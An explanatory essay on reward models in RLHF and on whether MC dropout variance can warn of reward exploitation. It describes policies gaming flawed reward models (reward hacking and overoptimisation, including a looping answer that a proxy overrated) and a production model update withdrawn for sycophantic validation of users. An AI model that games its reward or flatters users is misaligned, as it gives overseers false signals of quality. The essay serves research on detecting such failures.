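# Does Switching Off Dropout in Reward Models Discard a Useful Warning Signal?

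## Reward models, their exploitation, and two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score that predicts how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model scores responses in place of human judges, who could not grade every response the language model writes during training.

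Reward models, like all trained networks, make mistakes. The language model being trained, called the policy, can drift towards responses that score well because of those mistakes rather than because they are better. This is called reward exploitation, or reward hacking. Dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of a network, might help detect it with little compute, because a score that varies a lot when parts of the network are zeroed gives some reason to distrust it. Training code usually switches dropout off in reward models, chiefly to make results reproducible. Whether this discards a useful signal depends on how reward models go wrong and what kind of uncertainty could reveal their mistakes.

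### Learning a score from pairs

The training data for a reward model usually consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, from which an annotator picks the better one. The data contain no target scores, so the model has to learn to score responses from these choices.

The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on the method, derives it in two steps. Give every item a positive strength p, and let the probability that a judge picks item i over item j be p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Then write each strength as the exponential of a score r, which can be any number. The probability becomes

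P(i preferred to j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. Training minimises −log σ(gap), where the gap is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 when the gap is 1 and 1.31 when it is −1. Pairs that the network already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore change its weights very little.

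Developers typically build a reward model from an existing language model. They add a small linear layer that turns the model's internal representation at the last token into one number. They usually train for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

A reward model's scores are meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that adding a constant to every score for a given prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged, and that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A poem that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a recipe that scores 2 on another. The constant may also differ between reward models, which makes their scores for the same response hard to compare. Eisenstein and colleagues address this by adding a small term to the training objective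 that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

### How training uses the score

In reinforcement learning, the algorithm adjusts the policy π to maximise

average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the policy before this stage and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the new policy has moved. To estimate it, one samples responses from the new policy and averages the logarithm of how much more likely each is under the new policy than under the old. A divergence of 1 nat, the unit for natural logarithms, means that the policy's own responses have become about 2.7 times as likely, in the geometric average. According to the RLHF Book, this penalty is the most popular way of restraining the policy as of 2026.

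However, the penalty grows with distance from the starting point regardless of whether the reward model is reliable there. Eisenstein and colleagues make this point and add that developers want the policy to move away from its starting point wherever they can be confident of an improvement. The penalty is the same for a good new answer and a bad one if both were equally improbable under the old policy.

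Best-of-n sampling uses the score without any further training of the policy. One samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The usual formula for how far this moves from the original policy is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

A response that scores higher than a fraction u of all possible responses is n · u^(n−1) times as likely to be the winner of n draws as to come from a single draw. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over winners gives the formula. This assumes no ties, but a language model can produce the same text twice, so the formula is strictly an upper bound. It gives 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Experimenters like best-of-n because they can adjust the pressure just by changing n.

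### Overoptimisation and the gold reward model

Searching for high-scoring responses also turns up ones that the reward model overrates, and searching harder turns up more of them. This leads to overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls. The RLHF Book distinguishes this from overfitting, where a network does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy gets higher scores even on new prompts, but those higher scores no longer reflect better responses.

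Observing this requires knowing the true quality of many responses, and human labels are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense with a design that most later experiments copy. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Then they optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to measure how quality changed.

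The gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted it as d(α − βd) under best-of-n and as d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The coefficient α describes the early gain and β the later damage, and larger proxies had smaller β. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment up to n = 60,000. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given d. It worked like stopping the run early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

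*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024), a study of a Bayesian uncertainty penalty, includes an example of severe overoptimisation. The prompt asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community. The overoptimised policy named no company. It began with a passable sentence about evaluating donations and sponsorships, moved on to how companies should ensure transparency, and then repeated phrases like "ensure compliance and ensure quality and quality" until the text stopped. The proxy reward model scored this response 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9. During the run, the proxy score climbed steadily, but the gold score collapsed after a few thousand training steps.

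The proxy in that case had only 70 million parameters, but a less extreme version of the same problem has occurred in production. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recounts how OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 and rolled it back on April 28 because the model would validate nearly anything a user said. The training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics.

Gao and colleagues' explanation of why the gold score turns down also affects whether an uncertainty estimate could help. If the proxy score were just the gold score plus independent noise, selecting for a high proxy score would select partly for noise. If quality and noise were both normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of real quality on average. Noise of this kind can slow progress but never reverse it, so the observed reversal needs another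 cause. Gao and colleagues expect the main cause to be the reward model's failure on out-of-distribution responses, those unlike its training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it stops helping.

More labels would help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold design at a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and best-of-n up to 8,192. In their theoretical model, the possible gain in true quality grows as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The experiments fit this well, with the best gold score a proxy could deliver rising roughly as the square root of the logarithm of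 the number of comparisons (for the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises that square root by only 40%. If buying enough labels to make the reward model right everywhere is this expensive, it would be valuable to know where it is likely to be wrong.

The gold model is itself a network and may share errors with the proxies, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that the gold-model design leaves out any gap between what the labels record and what people want. A method that keeps the gold score from falling has therefore passed a test against only one stand-in for human judgement.

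### Dropout

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) proposed leaving out a random half of a network's hidden units on each training example, so that no unit could be useful only when a few specific others were present. The paper also interprets dropout as training a huge number of networks that share weights, since each random choice of units defines a different, thinner network. Using the full network afterwards approximates the average of these networks.

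During training, *Dropout* in PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, sets each element of a layer's input to zero with probability p, independently on every pass. It multiplies the remaining elements by 1/(1 − p) to compensate. With p = 0.1, a value of 1.8 becomes 0 one time in ten and 2.0 the other nine times, so its average stays at 1.8. In evaluation mode, values pass through unchanged, so dropout doesn't cause a reward model's score for the same response to vary.

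MC dropout (Monte Carlo dropout) means leaving dropout on when scoring. The reward model scores the same prompt and response several times, for example ten, with a different random set of units missing each time, and the spread of the scores is then examined. Suppose two responses both average 4.0, but one response's scores run from 3.8 to 4.2 and the other's from 1 to 7. In ordinary use, the two would look identical. Ten scores require nine extra passes through an existing network, whereas a deep ensemble (several reward models trained separately and compared) requires several networks. One possible reading of the spread, based on the view of dropout as model averaging, is that it reflects disagreement among many plausible reward models.

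### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model can be uncertain about a comparison either because annotators disagree about it or because the training data provides little information about it.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the labels, and more data would not reduce it. When two responses are about equally good, the correct preference probability is about 0.5 however many labels are collected. In one condition of their experiment, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability implied by the gold scores, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels contradicted the gold ranking. Even a proxy that had recovered the gold scores perfectly would have disagreed with about a third of its training labels.

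Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data would reduce it. Many different settings of a network's weights fit the same labelled pairs about equally well. The labels force these settings to give similar answers on text like the training pairs but don't constrain them on text that is very different, so epistemic uncertainty should rise on unfamiliar responses. Label noise has no such tendency, because how much people disagree about a response doesn't depend on whether the reward model was trained on similar ones.

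The looping answer about companies shows that the two kinds of uncertainty can differ widely. Hardly any annotator would prefer it to a sensible reply, so its aleatoric uncertainty is close to zero. A modest number of labels on similar text would presumably have trained the proxy to score it low. The proxy's error came from missing data, which even a perfect estimate of label noise would not have revealed.

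The Bradley-Terry probability does not measure epistemic uncertainty either. Taken at face value, a score of 7.1 for one answer and 0 for another implies a probability of 0.999 that the first is preferred. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating reward uncertainty, criticizes single scores in general for leaving out epistemic uncertainty. It also notes that one alternative, training the network to output a variance along with its score, captures label noise instead.

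*RewardUQ* puts an interval around each score and carries it through the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose two responses have scores of 3 and 2. The scores alone give a preference probability of 0.73, however uncertain they are. If each score could be off by 0.5, the gap lies between 0 and 2, and the probability between 0.50 and 0.88. If each could be off by 2, the gap lies between −3 and 5, and the probability between 0.05 and 0.99.

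### What a useful warning would have to do

A single score does not show whether the reward model has overrated a response. A useful uncertainty estimate would distinguish the looping answer's 7.1 from a 7.1 that a response deserved. It would have to flag the new responses that the reward model overrates without flagging those that are better. Detecting that a response is new would not be enough, because optimisation works by generating responses that the old policy seldom produced, and the KL divergence already measures that. Gao and colleagues' example of length shows how an uncertainty estimate could fail. If every plausible interpretation of the training pairs implies that longer is better, the scores for an absurdly long answer may agree closely and all be too high.

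How good the estimate must be also depends on how developers use it. *RewardUQ* lists several applications in the literature, and it helps here to separate three uses.

Developers can subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward. In the simplest version, which Yang and colleagues use, the reward is the score minus k times the standard deviation. With k = 1, a response with a score of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 drops to 2.5, and loses to one with a score of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which drops to 2.8. This is the most demanding use of the uncertainty estimate. The estimate has to be the right size relative to the score, because a penalty that is too small changes nothing and one that is too large stops the policy from improving. The estimate also becomes part of what the policy optimises, so the search will also find responses where the score is too high and the uncertainty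 is too low.

Developers can use a reward model's uncertainty estimates to send the most uncertain responses to a person or a stronger model for review. Only the ranking of the estimates matters here, not their scale. If reviewers have time for 2% of responses, the bad ones need to rank among the most uncertain 2%. False alarms waste reviewers' time, and exploits ranked below the cutoff keep their full reward.

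Developers can also use uncertainty estimates to choose which pairs to label next, which is called active learning. Labels on pairs with high epistemic uncertainty give the reward model new information, while spending the labeling budget on pairs that are merely contentious yields nearly random labels. A mediocre estimate does the least harm in this use, because at worst the chosen labels are somewhat less useful than a random batch.

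## Why training code switches dropout off

Reward models seem to have inherited this setting from the policy. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an early OpenAI project that used RLHF to summarise Reddit posts, and lists more than 20 implementation details. Detail 7 is to disable dropout, for reasons that concern PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm that adjusts the policy. With dropout on, the policy assigns different probabilities to the same tokens on each pass, which makes the KL penalty unreliable and distorts a ratio that PPO uses to limit its updates. Only the last sentence of the detail mentions other networks, saying that Huang and colleagues also disabled dropout "for consistency" in reward model training and in supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which the model learns to imitate human-written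 answers.

The practice goes back at least to 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI wrote, "We do not use dropout for policy training." Their released code also trains the policy without dropout, as *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) points out. For that paper, Hugging Face, a company that maintains widely used open-source AI libraries, rebuilt the code and listed its details separately for the policy and the reward model, with dropout only under the policy. The rule therefore started with the policy, and by 2024 it also covered the reward model, for the stated reason of consistency.

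### How dropout upsets PPO

PPO works in rounds. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the code records the probability of each token. The algorithm then goes over that batch several times, changing the policy's weights as it goes. After the first change, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses, so PPO keeps track of how far each token's probability has moved:

ratio = probability under the current weights / probability at the time of sampling.

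It then maximises

min(ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where A, the advantage, measures how much better things turned out than expected, and ε is typically 0.2. If a token had a positive advantage, PPO raises its probability until the ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that the expression stays flat, so the token stops affecting the weights. For a token with a negative advantage, the same happens below 0.8.

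At the start of a round the weights have not changed, so every ratio should be exactly 1. With dropout on, though, a token might have a probability of 0.30 under the mask used when the policy generated it and 0.24 under the new mask drawn for the update. The ratio is then 0.8, which is already PPO's lower limit for one round, before any learning has taken place. If the masks were swapped, the ratio would be 1.25, above the upper limit, and a good token would not contribute to the update.

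The same noise affects the KL penalty. The logarithm of 0.30/0.24 is 0.22, so a policy identical to its starting point could appear to have moved 0.22 nats on this one token, in either direction. If all 53 tokens of a short summary had independent errors of this size, the total would typically be off by about 1.6 nats, which is nearly the divergence that best-of-16 produces. But Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* multiplies the divergence by 0.05 by default, which would reduce the error to 0.08 points of reward. The noise probably does more damage to the ratio than to the penalty.

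The numbers 0.30 and 0.24 are only an illustration, and real masks can shift a probability more. Hausknecht and Wagener (2022), in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect in small networks that output continuous actions. They chose the most likely action under one mask and looked up its log probability under another. In a four-layer GPT (the type of network behind most language models), that log probability averaged −1.14 with a dropout rate of 0.1, against −0.83 without dropout. The gap corresponds to a typical ratio of 0.73, which is outside PPO's usual range. A simpler feedforward network showed a gap of that size only at a dropout rate of about 0.75. These networks were untrained, and Hausknecht and Wagener report that the effect grows during training.

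They also added dropout to the policies in three open reinforcement learning libraries and trained them to make a simulated robot run. In one library, all sixteen PPO runs crashed with invalid numbers. In another, every run finished, but PPO's performance fell by 21% on average. Some versions of PPO end a round early if the policy has changed too much, and noise from the dropout masks triggered this immediately, so the policy never learned anything. GPT policies trained with PPO and dropout did no better than acting at random.

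### Keeping the masks

Hausknecht and Wagener's remedy, consistent dropout, saves the mask along with the action and reuses it in the update. In the example above, the token's probability would again be 0.30, and the ratio would stay at 1 until the weights changed.

Reusing the stored mask gives an unbiased policy gradient because the mask m can be treated as part of what the policy chooses. In situation s, the probability of choosing both action a and mask m is then p(m) · π(a | s, m). Masks come from a fixed random process, so p(m) does not depend on the weights and disappears when we take the gradient of the logarithm. This leaves the gradient of log π(a | s, m), which is the gradient computed with the stored mask. Averaging over many fresh masks is also correct in theory, but when tested, even 100 masks gave an estimate too noisy to learn from.

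With stored masks, PPO recovered most of the lost performance on the robot tasks. On the running task, with a dropout rate of 0.1, fresh masks gave 61% of the score that PPO achieved without dropout, and stored masks gave 95%. At a rate of 0.5, the figures were 7% and 55%. GPT policies trained stably at every dropout rate tested. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and in Breakout at a rate of 0.5, fresh masks did better than stored ones.

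This shows that PPO and dropout can work together, although nobody training a policy needs them to. Runs without dropout scored slightly higher on average than runs with consistent dropout, at least when Hausknecht and Wagener tested on the same environment they trained on. Their networks were tiny compared with language models, and each average comes from three runs. For someone who only wants a good policy, switching dropout off is simpler than storing masks and seems to do little harm.

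### The reward model has no ratio

The argument about PPO does not apply to the reward model. Reinforcement learning does not change the reward model's weights, and PPO only combines its score with the KL penalty to compute the advantages. The probabilities in the ratio and the KL divergence all come from the policy and the model it started from. Every ratio would therefore still be 1 at the start of a round if the reward model had dropout on.

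Leaving dropout on would make the rewards noisy. If two responses have average scores of 4.0 and 3.5, and random masks move each score by a standard deviation of 0.5, the worse response would score higher about 24% of the time with one mask per response. Averaging ten masks per response reduces this to about 1%, but scoring then takes ten times as much compute. In reinforcement learning, the noise averages out over many responses, though the policy learns more slowly. The noise does more harm in best-of-n sampling, because picking the highest score favours responses whose masks happened to raise their scores.

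Developers also switch dropout off for reproducibility. They want a response to get the same score each time, which helps them find bugs and compare runs. The documentation of EasyDeL, an open training library, recommends disabling dropout in reward models for "more deterministic behavior". For a similar reason, developers run language-model judges at temperature zero, where they always pick the most likely token. But results can be reproducible even with dropout on. As in consistent dropout, one can draw ten random masks once and use them for every response, so that a given response always gets the same ten scores and the same spread. The drawback is that, if the spread affected the reward, the policy might learn to write responses that score well under those ten masks in particular.

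Switching dropout off in every network is also easier to remember and debug than making an exception for the reward model. This is a sensible reason if dropout in the reward model has no use, but a weak one if dropout provides a warning of exploitation.

### Training, scoring and auditing

"Disabling dropout in the reward model" can refer to three different decisions:

- Dropout during reward model training changes the weights that the network ends up with. This is the setting that Huang and colleagues turned off for consistency.
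- Dropout during scoring changes the rewards that the policy learns from. This is where noise does its damage.
- Dropout during an audit pass changes neither. The reward model first scores the response normally, and the policy learns from that score. The code then runs MC dropout separately, only to measure the spread.

A developer could decide separately whether to use dropout in training, scoring and auditing, for example by training a reward model with dropout, scoring with it off and auditing with it on. No objection to noisy rewards would then apply, as long as the spread of scores in the audit does not affect the reward. The remaining drawback is the compute for the extra passes, which the developer could limit to a sample of the responses.

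Some evidence supports scoring with dropout off even after training with it on. Hausknecht and Wagener tested their finished policies both ways, and switching dropout off improved the final score by an average of 2% at a dropout rate of 0.1, 17% at 0.25 and 46% at 0.5. Those were policies, not reward models, but it would be surprising if a reward model gave its best single score with a random part of the network missing. A separate audit pass can collect the masked scores to check for warning signs without changing the ordinary score.

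Training code can switch dropout off in two ways, and an audit has to account for which one was used. Evaluation mode leaves the dropout rate unchanged, so returning to training mode brings the randomness back. The other way is to set the rate itself to zero. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.training._model_util* shows that torchtune, a library for fine-tuning language models, does this with a short function that goes through the network's dropout layers, prints a warning for each one with a non-zero rate and sets the rate to zero. Training mode then has no effect on those layers, so an audit with ten passes would produce ten identical scores, which a careless developer might read as complete confidence. Dropout layers contain no trained weights, so anyone who notices can easily restore the old rate.

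### The defaults in open libraries

The defaults in TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models after pretraining, are nearly the reverse of what you would expect from the PPO argument. In *Reward Modeling*, Hugging Face's guide to its reward model trainer, the option `disable_dropout` was on by default in April 2025 and still was in August 2026. Its description, "Whether to disable dropout in the model", gives no reason for the default.

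The same option is off by default in two of TRL's policy trainers, so any dropout in the policy stays active. These trainers use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), alternatives to PPO that compare several responses to the same prompt. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for GRPO explains that disabling dropout helps when training with a reference model, because it stops the model from producing different log probabilities for the same input. This is the argument of Detail 7. It applies to these policies and not to the reward model, yet TRL disables dropout by default in the reward model and leaves it on in the policies.

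GRPO's other defaults make this less odd. Its KL coefficient is zero and it goes over each batch only once, so the noise can do less damage. RLOO is harder to explain this way because its default KL coefficient in Hugging Face's code is 0.05, which adds a penalty that depends on comparing two sets of log probabilities.

TRL's PPO trainer, now in the experimental part of the library, has no dropout option among its listed settings. Hugging Face based it on Huang and colleagues' implementation. The trainer's guide advises users to check that the average ratio stays around 1.0, and says a value such as 2.0 or 0.1 suggests that the policy is changing too drastically. Dropout would make this check less informative, since such a value could come from the dropout masks alone.

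The EasyDeL library disables dropout in reward model training by default. verl, a library for reinforcement learning on language models, has a setting that overrides a policy's original configuration, and its documentation says the main use is to change dropout.

Even without dropout, the probabilities in current training runs don't match exactly. Developers often save time by generating responses with a separate fast program, such as vLLM, and computing the updates in the training code. *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, part of the documentation for another training library, SWIFT, warns that this can affect the stability of GRPO training. TRL's GRPO trainer corrects for it by default. To gain speed, developers have accepted some irreproducibility in the policy, where it does the most harm, and found ways to manage it. A useful warning signal from the reward model might justify some extra trouble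 too.

### What is left to switch off

These options matter only if the network has dropout. TRL's April 2025 guide builds its example reward model from GPT-2, a 2019 model with a standard dropout rate of 0.1, so the default setting makes a difference there. The August 2026 guide starts from Qwen 3 0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba. Disabling dropout has no effect on that model because its public configuration already sets the rate to zero.

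Like Qwen's, the public configurations of Meta's Llama models set dropout to zero. This is probably because a model trained on an enormous amount of text, most of it seen only once or a few times, has little opportunity to overfit and so little need for dropout. The developers of most recent open models probably pretrained them without dropout, although they could have trained with it and then published a configuration that sets it to zero. Zero dropout rates would also explain why TRL can leave dropout enabled in its policy trainers without much trouble, since enabling it has no effect on many models.

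Fine-tuning can also introduce dropout. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original network and trains small additional matrices, called adapters, alongside it. Adapters can have their own dropout, and TRL's 2025 example for reward models sets it to 0.1. Hugging Face's guide does not specify whether `disable_dropout` also covers the adapter. If adapter dropout stays on, it randomly changes only what the adapter adds to the network's output. The frozen part would give the same result every time, so any spread in the scores would come from what the reward model learned from preference data, not from the much larger amount it learned in pretraining.

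The default in the training code often discards nothing when a reward model is built on a recent open model, because that model never used dropout. A developer who wants the warning signal has to add dropout, either during preference training or during the audit. Preference training usually makes a single pass over the data, which would give the network little time to adapt to missing units. Adding dropout only during the audit would apply random masks to a network trained without them, and it is not clear that the resulting spread would mean anything.

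## What the variance of a reward model with dropout measures

Random dropout masks make the scores of almost any network vary, so treating that variation as uncertainty needs justification. The standard one comes from Gal and Ghahramani (2015), who argued in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that ordinary dropout training amounts to approximate Bayesian inference over a network's weights, and that each mask at scoring time gives a sample from the approximate posterior.

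### Dropout training as approximate inference

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights ω before any data. Combining it with the training data gives a posterior, which favours weights that explain the data well. An ideal Bayesian reward model would score a response under every possible setting of the weights and average the scores by posterior probability. The variance across settings would be its epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network, so Gal and Ghahramani approximate it:

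1. They choose a simpler distribution, q(ω), to stand in for the posterior. Each weight matrix in q is a fixed matrix M with a random set of its columns zeroed, so drawing weights from q is the same as drawing a dropout mask.
2. They look for the M that brings q closest to the posterior in KL divergence. This means minimising −E[log p(data | ω)] + KL(q ‖ prior), where E is the average over draws from q.
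3. They estimate the first term with one random mask per training example, which gives the usual training loss with dropout on.
4. With a Gaussian prior, the second term is roughly a multiple of the sum of squared weights, which is ordinary weight decay.

Anyone who trains with dropout and weight decay is therefore already minimising this objective. To apply this, one scores a response under K random masks. The mean of the K scores estimates the predictive mean, and their variance estimates the epistemic uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani add a constant to the variance to account for measurement noise, but a reward model doesn't need one because the Bradley-Terry formula already accounts for label noise.

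The argument also applies to preference pairs, because −log σ(gap) is a negative log-likelihood too. Strictly, it requires scoring both responses in a pair with the same draw of the weights, and so with the same dropout mask. The training objective for MC dropout in *RewardUQ* has this form. Standard dropout layers instead draw a new mask for each response and, in a language model, for each token. It is unclear how much this departure from the theory matters.

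Gal and Ghahramani illustrated the method with about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. For a date far beyond the data, a network with dropout off predicted a senseless value and gave no indication of uncertainty. With dropout on, the prediction was just as bad, but the spread across masks was large. They also compared MC dropout with two specialised Bayesian methods on ten regression datasets, and MC dropout gave the true answers a higher average log probability on all ten. The training and test sets were random splits of the same data, so this comparison covers only familiar inputs. The carbon dioxide example is more relevant to reward exploitation, but it is only an illustration.

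### Masks before a linear scoring layer

The last step of a reward model is usually linear. The score is r = Σ wᵢzᵢ, where the zᵢ are the features that the rest of the network computes and the wᵢ are their weights. Suppose dropout acts only on these features. It multiplies each one by mᵢ/(1 − p), where p is the dropout rate and mᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. This multiplier averages 1. The variance of mᵢ is p(1 − p), so the multiplier's variance is p(1 − p)/(1 − p)² = p/(1 − p). The masks on different features are independent, so their variances add:

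Var(r) = p/(1 − p) · Σ wᵢ²zᵢ².

*Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, derives an equivalent expression for linear regression.

The variance depends on how individual features contribute to the score. With p = 0.1, the factor in front of the formula is 1/9. For a score of 4, the standard deviation is then 0.33 if sixteen features contribute 0.25 each, 1.33 if one feature contributes all 4 points, and 3.9 if one feature adds 10 and another subtracts 6. A score that rests on a few large contributions is fragile in the sense that dropping one of them changes it a lot, and this might sometimes go with exploitation.

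However, the formula has no term for the amount of training data. Two reward models with the same weights give the same spread, even if one learned them from 500 pairs and the other from 500,000. The spread can also be small when the training data say nothing about a feature that matters for the response. Suppose a feature is zero for every training response. The data then provide no information about its weight, and weight decay pulls the weight towards zero. If the policy finds a response that activates the feature strongly, wᵢ²zᵢ² is still close to zero and the masks produce hardly any spread. A Bayesian last layer would be most uncertain about that weight.

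A policy can also raise its reward by exaggerating whatever the reward model scores highly, even if developers subtract one standard deviation as a penalty. If every contribution to the score doubles, a score of 4 with a standard deviation of 1 becomes 8 with a standard deviation of 2, and the penalized reward rises from 3 to 6. Most language models rescale their features to a roughly fixed length before the last layer, which limits this exaggeration but also caps the standard deviation for very strange responses.

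The spread of a single score also includes variation that has no bearing on preferences. If a feature of the prompt adds 6 points to every response, that feature alone gives each score a standard deviation of 2, although it never affects which response wins. Preference data do not determine such constants, as Eisenstein and colleagues pointed out. Applying the same masks to all responses to a prompt and measuring the spread of the score differences cancels the shared contribution. For two responses with features z and z′, the variance of the difference is p/(1 − p) · Σ wᵢ²(zᵢ − zᵢ′)².

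### How the training data affect the spread

The data do influence the spread indirectly, through the weights. For squared error, averaging the training loss over all masks gives

Σ (error without masks)² + Σ (variance of the output under masks),

where both sums run over the training examples. *Deep Insights* derives this for the linear case. Dropout training therefore pushes the spread down on the training examples and does nothing directly about it elsewhere. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect more spread on unfamiliar responses.

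A similar result holds approximately for the Bradley-Terry loss. Dropout adds about ½ · σ(gap) · (1 − σ(gap)) times the variance of the gap to the expected loss on each pair. That factor is 0.125 when the two scores are equal and 0.003 when they are 5 apart, so the pressure to reduce variance comes almost entirely from close comparisons.

A linear layer can respond to this pressure only in a limited way because it has only one weight per feature. Shrinking that weight to reduce the spread on poems in the training data also reduces it on any strange new response that uses the same feature. A deep network can reduce the spread on the training poems without reducing it equally on the new response.

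### Masks in deeper layers

When masks act on the units hᵢ of an earlier layer, the rest of the network transforms the disturbance before it reaches the score, and there is no exact formula. For small disturbances,

Var(r) ≈ p/(1 − p) · Σ (hᵢ · ∂r/∂hᵢ)².

The derivative ∂r/∂hᵢ, which measures how strongly unit i affects the score, replaces the fixed weight wᵢ and varies from one response to another. The spread will be large where the score is sensitive to small changes inside the network, which may well be true for text unlike anything in training. But the formula doesn't include the number of nearby training examples. The score can also be insensitive to these changes and still be wrong, for instance if the network has learned that longer responses are always better.

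If dropout is applied only before the last layer, the variance leaves out uncertainty about the features computed by earlier layers. If those layers give a nonsensical response features similar to those of a good answer, its reward will also have a similar variance. Dropout in the earlier layers might disturb the computation that produced the misleading features. The appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) describes dropout before only some layers as a mixture of Bayesian estimates and single best guesses, and reports that dropout before every layer gave much better results on some networks.

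The spread also depends on the type of network. In the carbon dioxide experiment, it kept growing with distance from the data in a network with ReLU units, whose output can rise without limit. It stayed bounded in a network with tanh units, whose output levels off. Both networks used the same data, so the growth was partly due to the architecture.

*RewardUQ* uses a language model fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reward of a response is a multiple of log(π(response)/π₀(response)), where π is the fine-tuned model and π₀ is the original. The dropout masks act late in the model, just before the layer that predicts the next token rather than before a linear scoring layer, so each mask changes the probabilities of all the tokens in the response.

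### Whether the spread shrinks as data accumulate

Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread of a dropout network's outputs need not shrink with more data, even though epistemic uncertainty should. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) states the objection as a lemma: copying the whole training set any number of times doesn't change the distribution of a dropout network's outputs. This is because the training loss is an average over examples, so copying them all doesn't change the loss or the weights that minimise it, and the dropout rate doesn't depend on the data.

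Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived", but fresh data have nearly the same effect. Take a model with a single weight, inputs that all equal 1, and labels equal to 2 plus noise with a variance of 1. With p = 0.1, dropout training settles on a weight of about 1.8 and the masks give a standard deviation of about 0.6, whether there are a hundred examples or a million. With a standard normal prior, the exact posterior's standard deviation falls from 0.1 after a hundred examples to 0.001 after a million.

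How much harm this does depends on what the spread is used for. During a single run of reinforcement learning, the reward model is usually frozen, so its training data don't grow. If the spread is too wide by the same factor everywhere, a smaller penalty coefficient corrects it, and the ranking of responses for human review doesn't change. The risk is greater in active learning, because if a thousand new labels on poems leave the spread on poems as wide as before, the algorithm will keep selecting poems for labeling.

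The same insensitivity to data could also appear within one training set, where it would matter for every use of the variance. A reward model may have seen 50,000 answers to factual questions and 50 legal contracts. A warning signal should be stronger for the contracts, but Osband's lemma gives some reason to doubt that the variance across dropout masks will be higher for them. The lemma doesn't rule this out, because a deep network's sensitivity to the masks may differ between the two kinds of text for other reasons.

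### Choosing the dropout rate

In the linear formula, the standard deviation is proportional to √(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.33 at a dropout rate of 0.1, 0.5 at 0.2 and 1 at 0.5. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore triples the reported uncertainty, even though the weights stay the same. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) measures uncertainty in language models with 100 masks at a rate of 0.1, and confirms that its estimate of epistemic uncertainty rises with the rate. *UAT-LITE* (2026) sets the rates in pretrained language models by hand, using a different rate for each type of component, from 0.1 in the embeddings to 0.3 in the feed-forward layers.

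Training with dropout can partly offset the effect of the dropout rate on the spread of predictions. When Gal and Ghahramani trained tanh networks at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the spread was larger at 0.2 at first, but almost the same at both rates by the end of training. A reward model trained for only one pass over its preference data may not train long enough for the difference to shrink this much.

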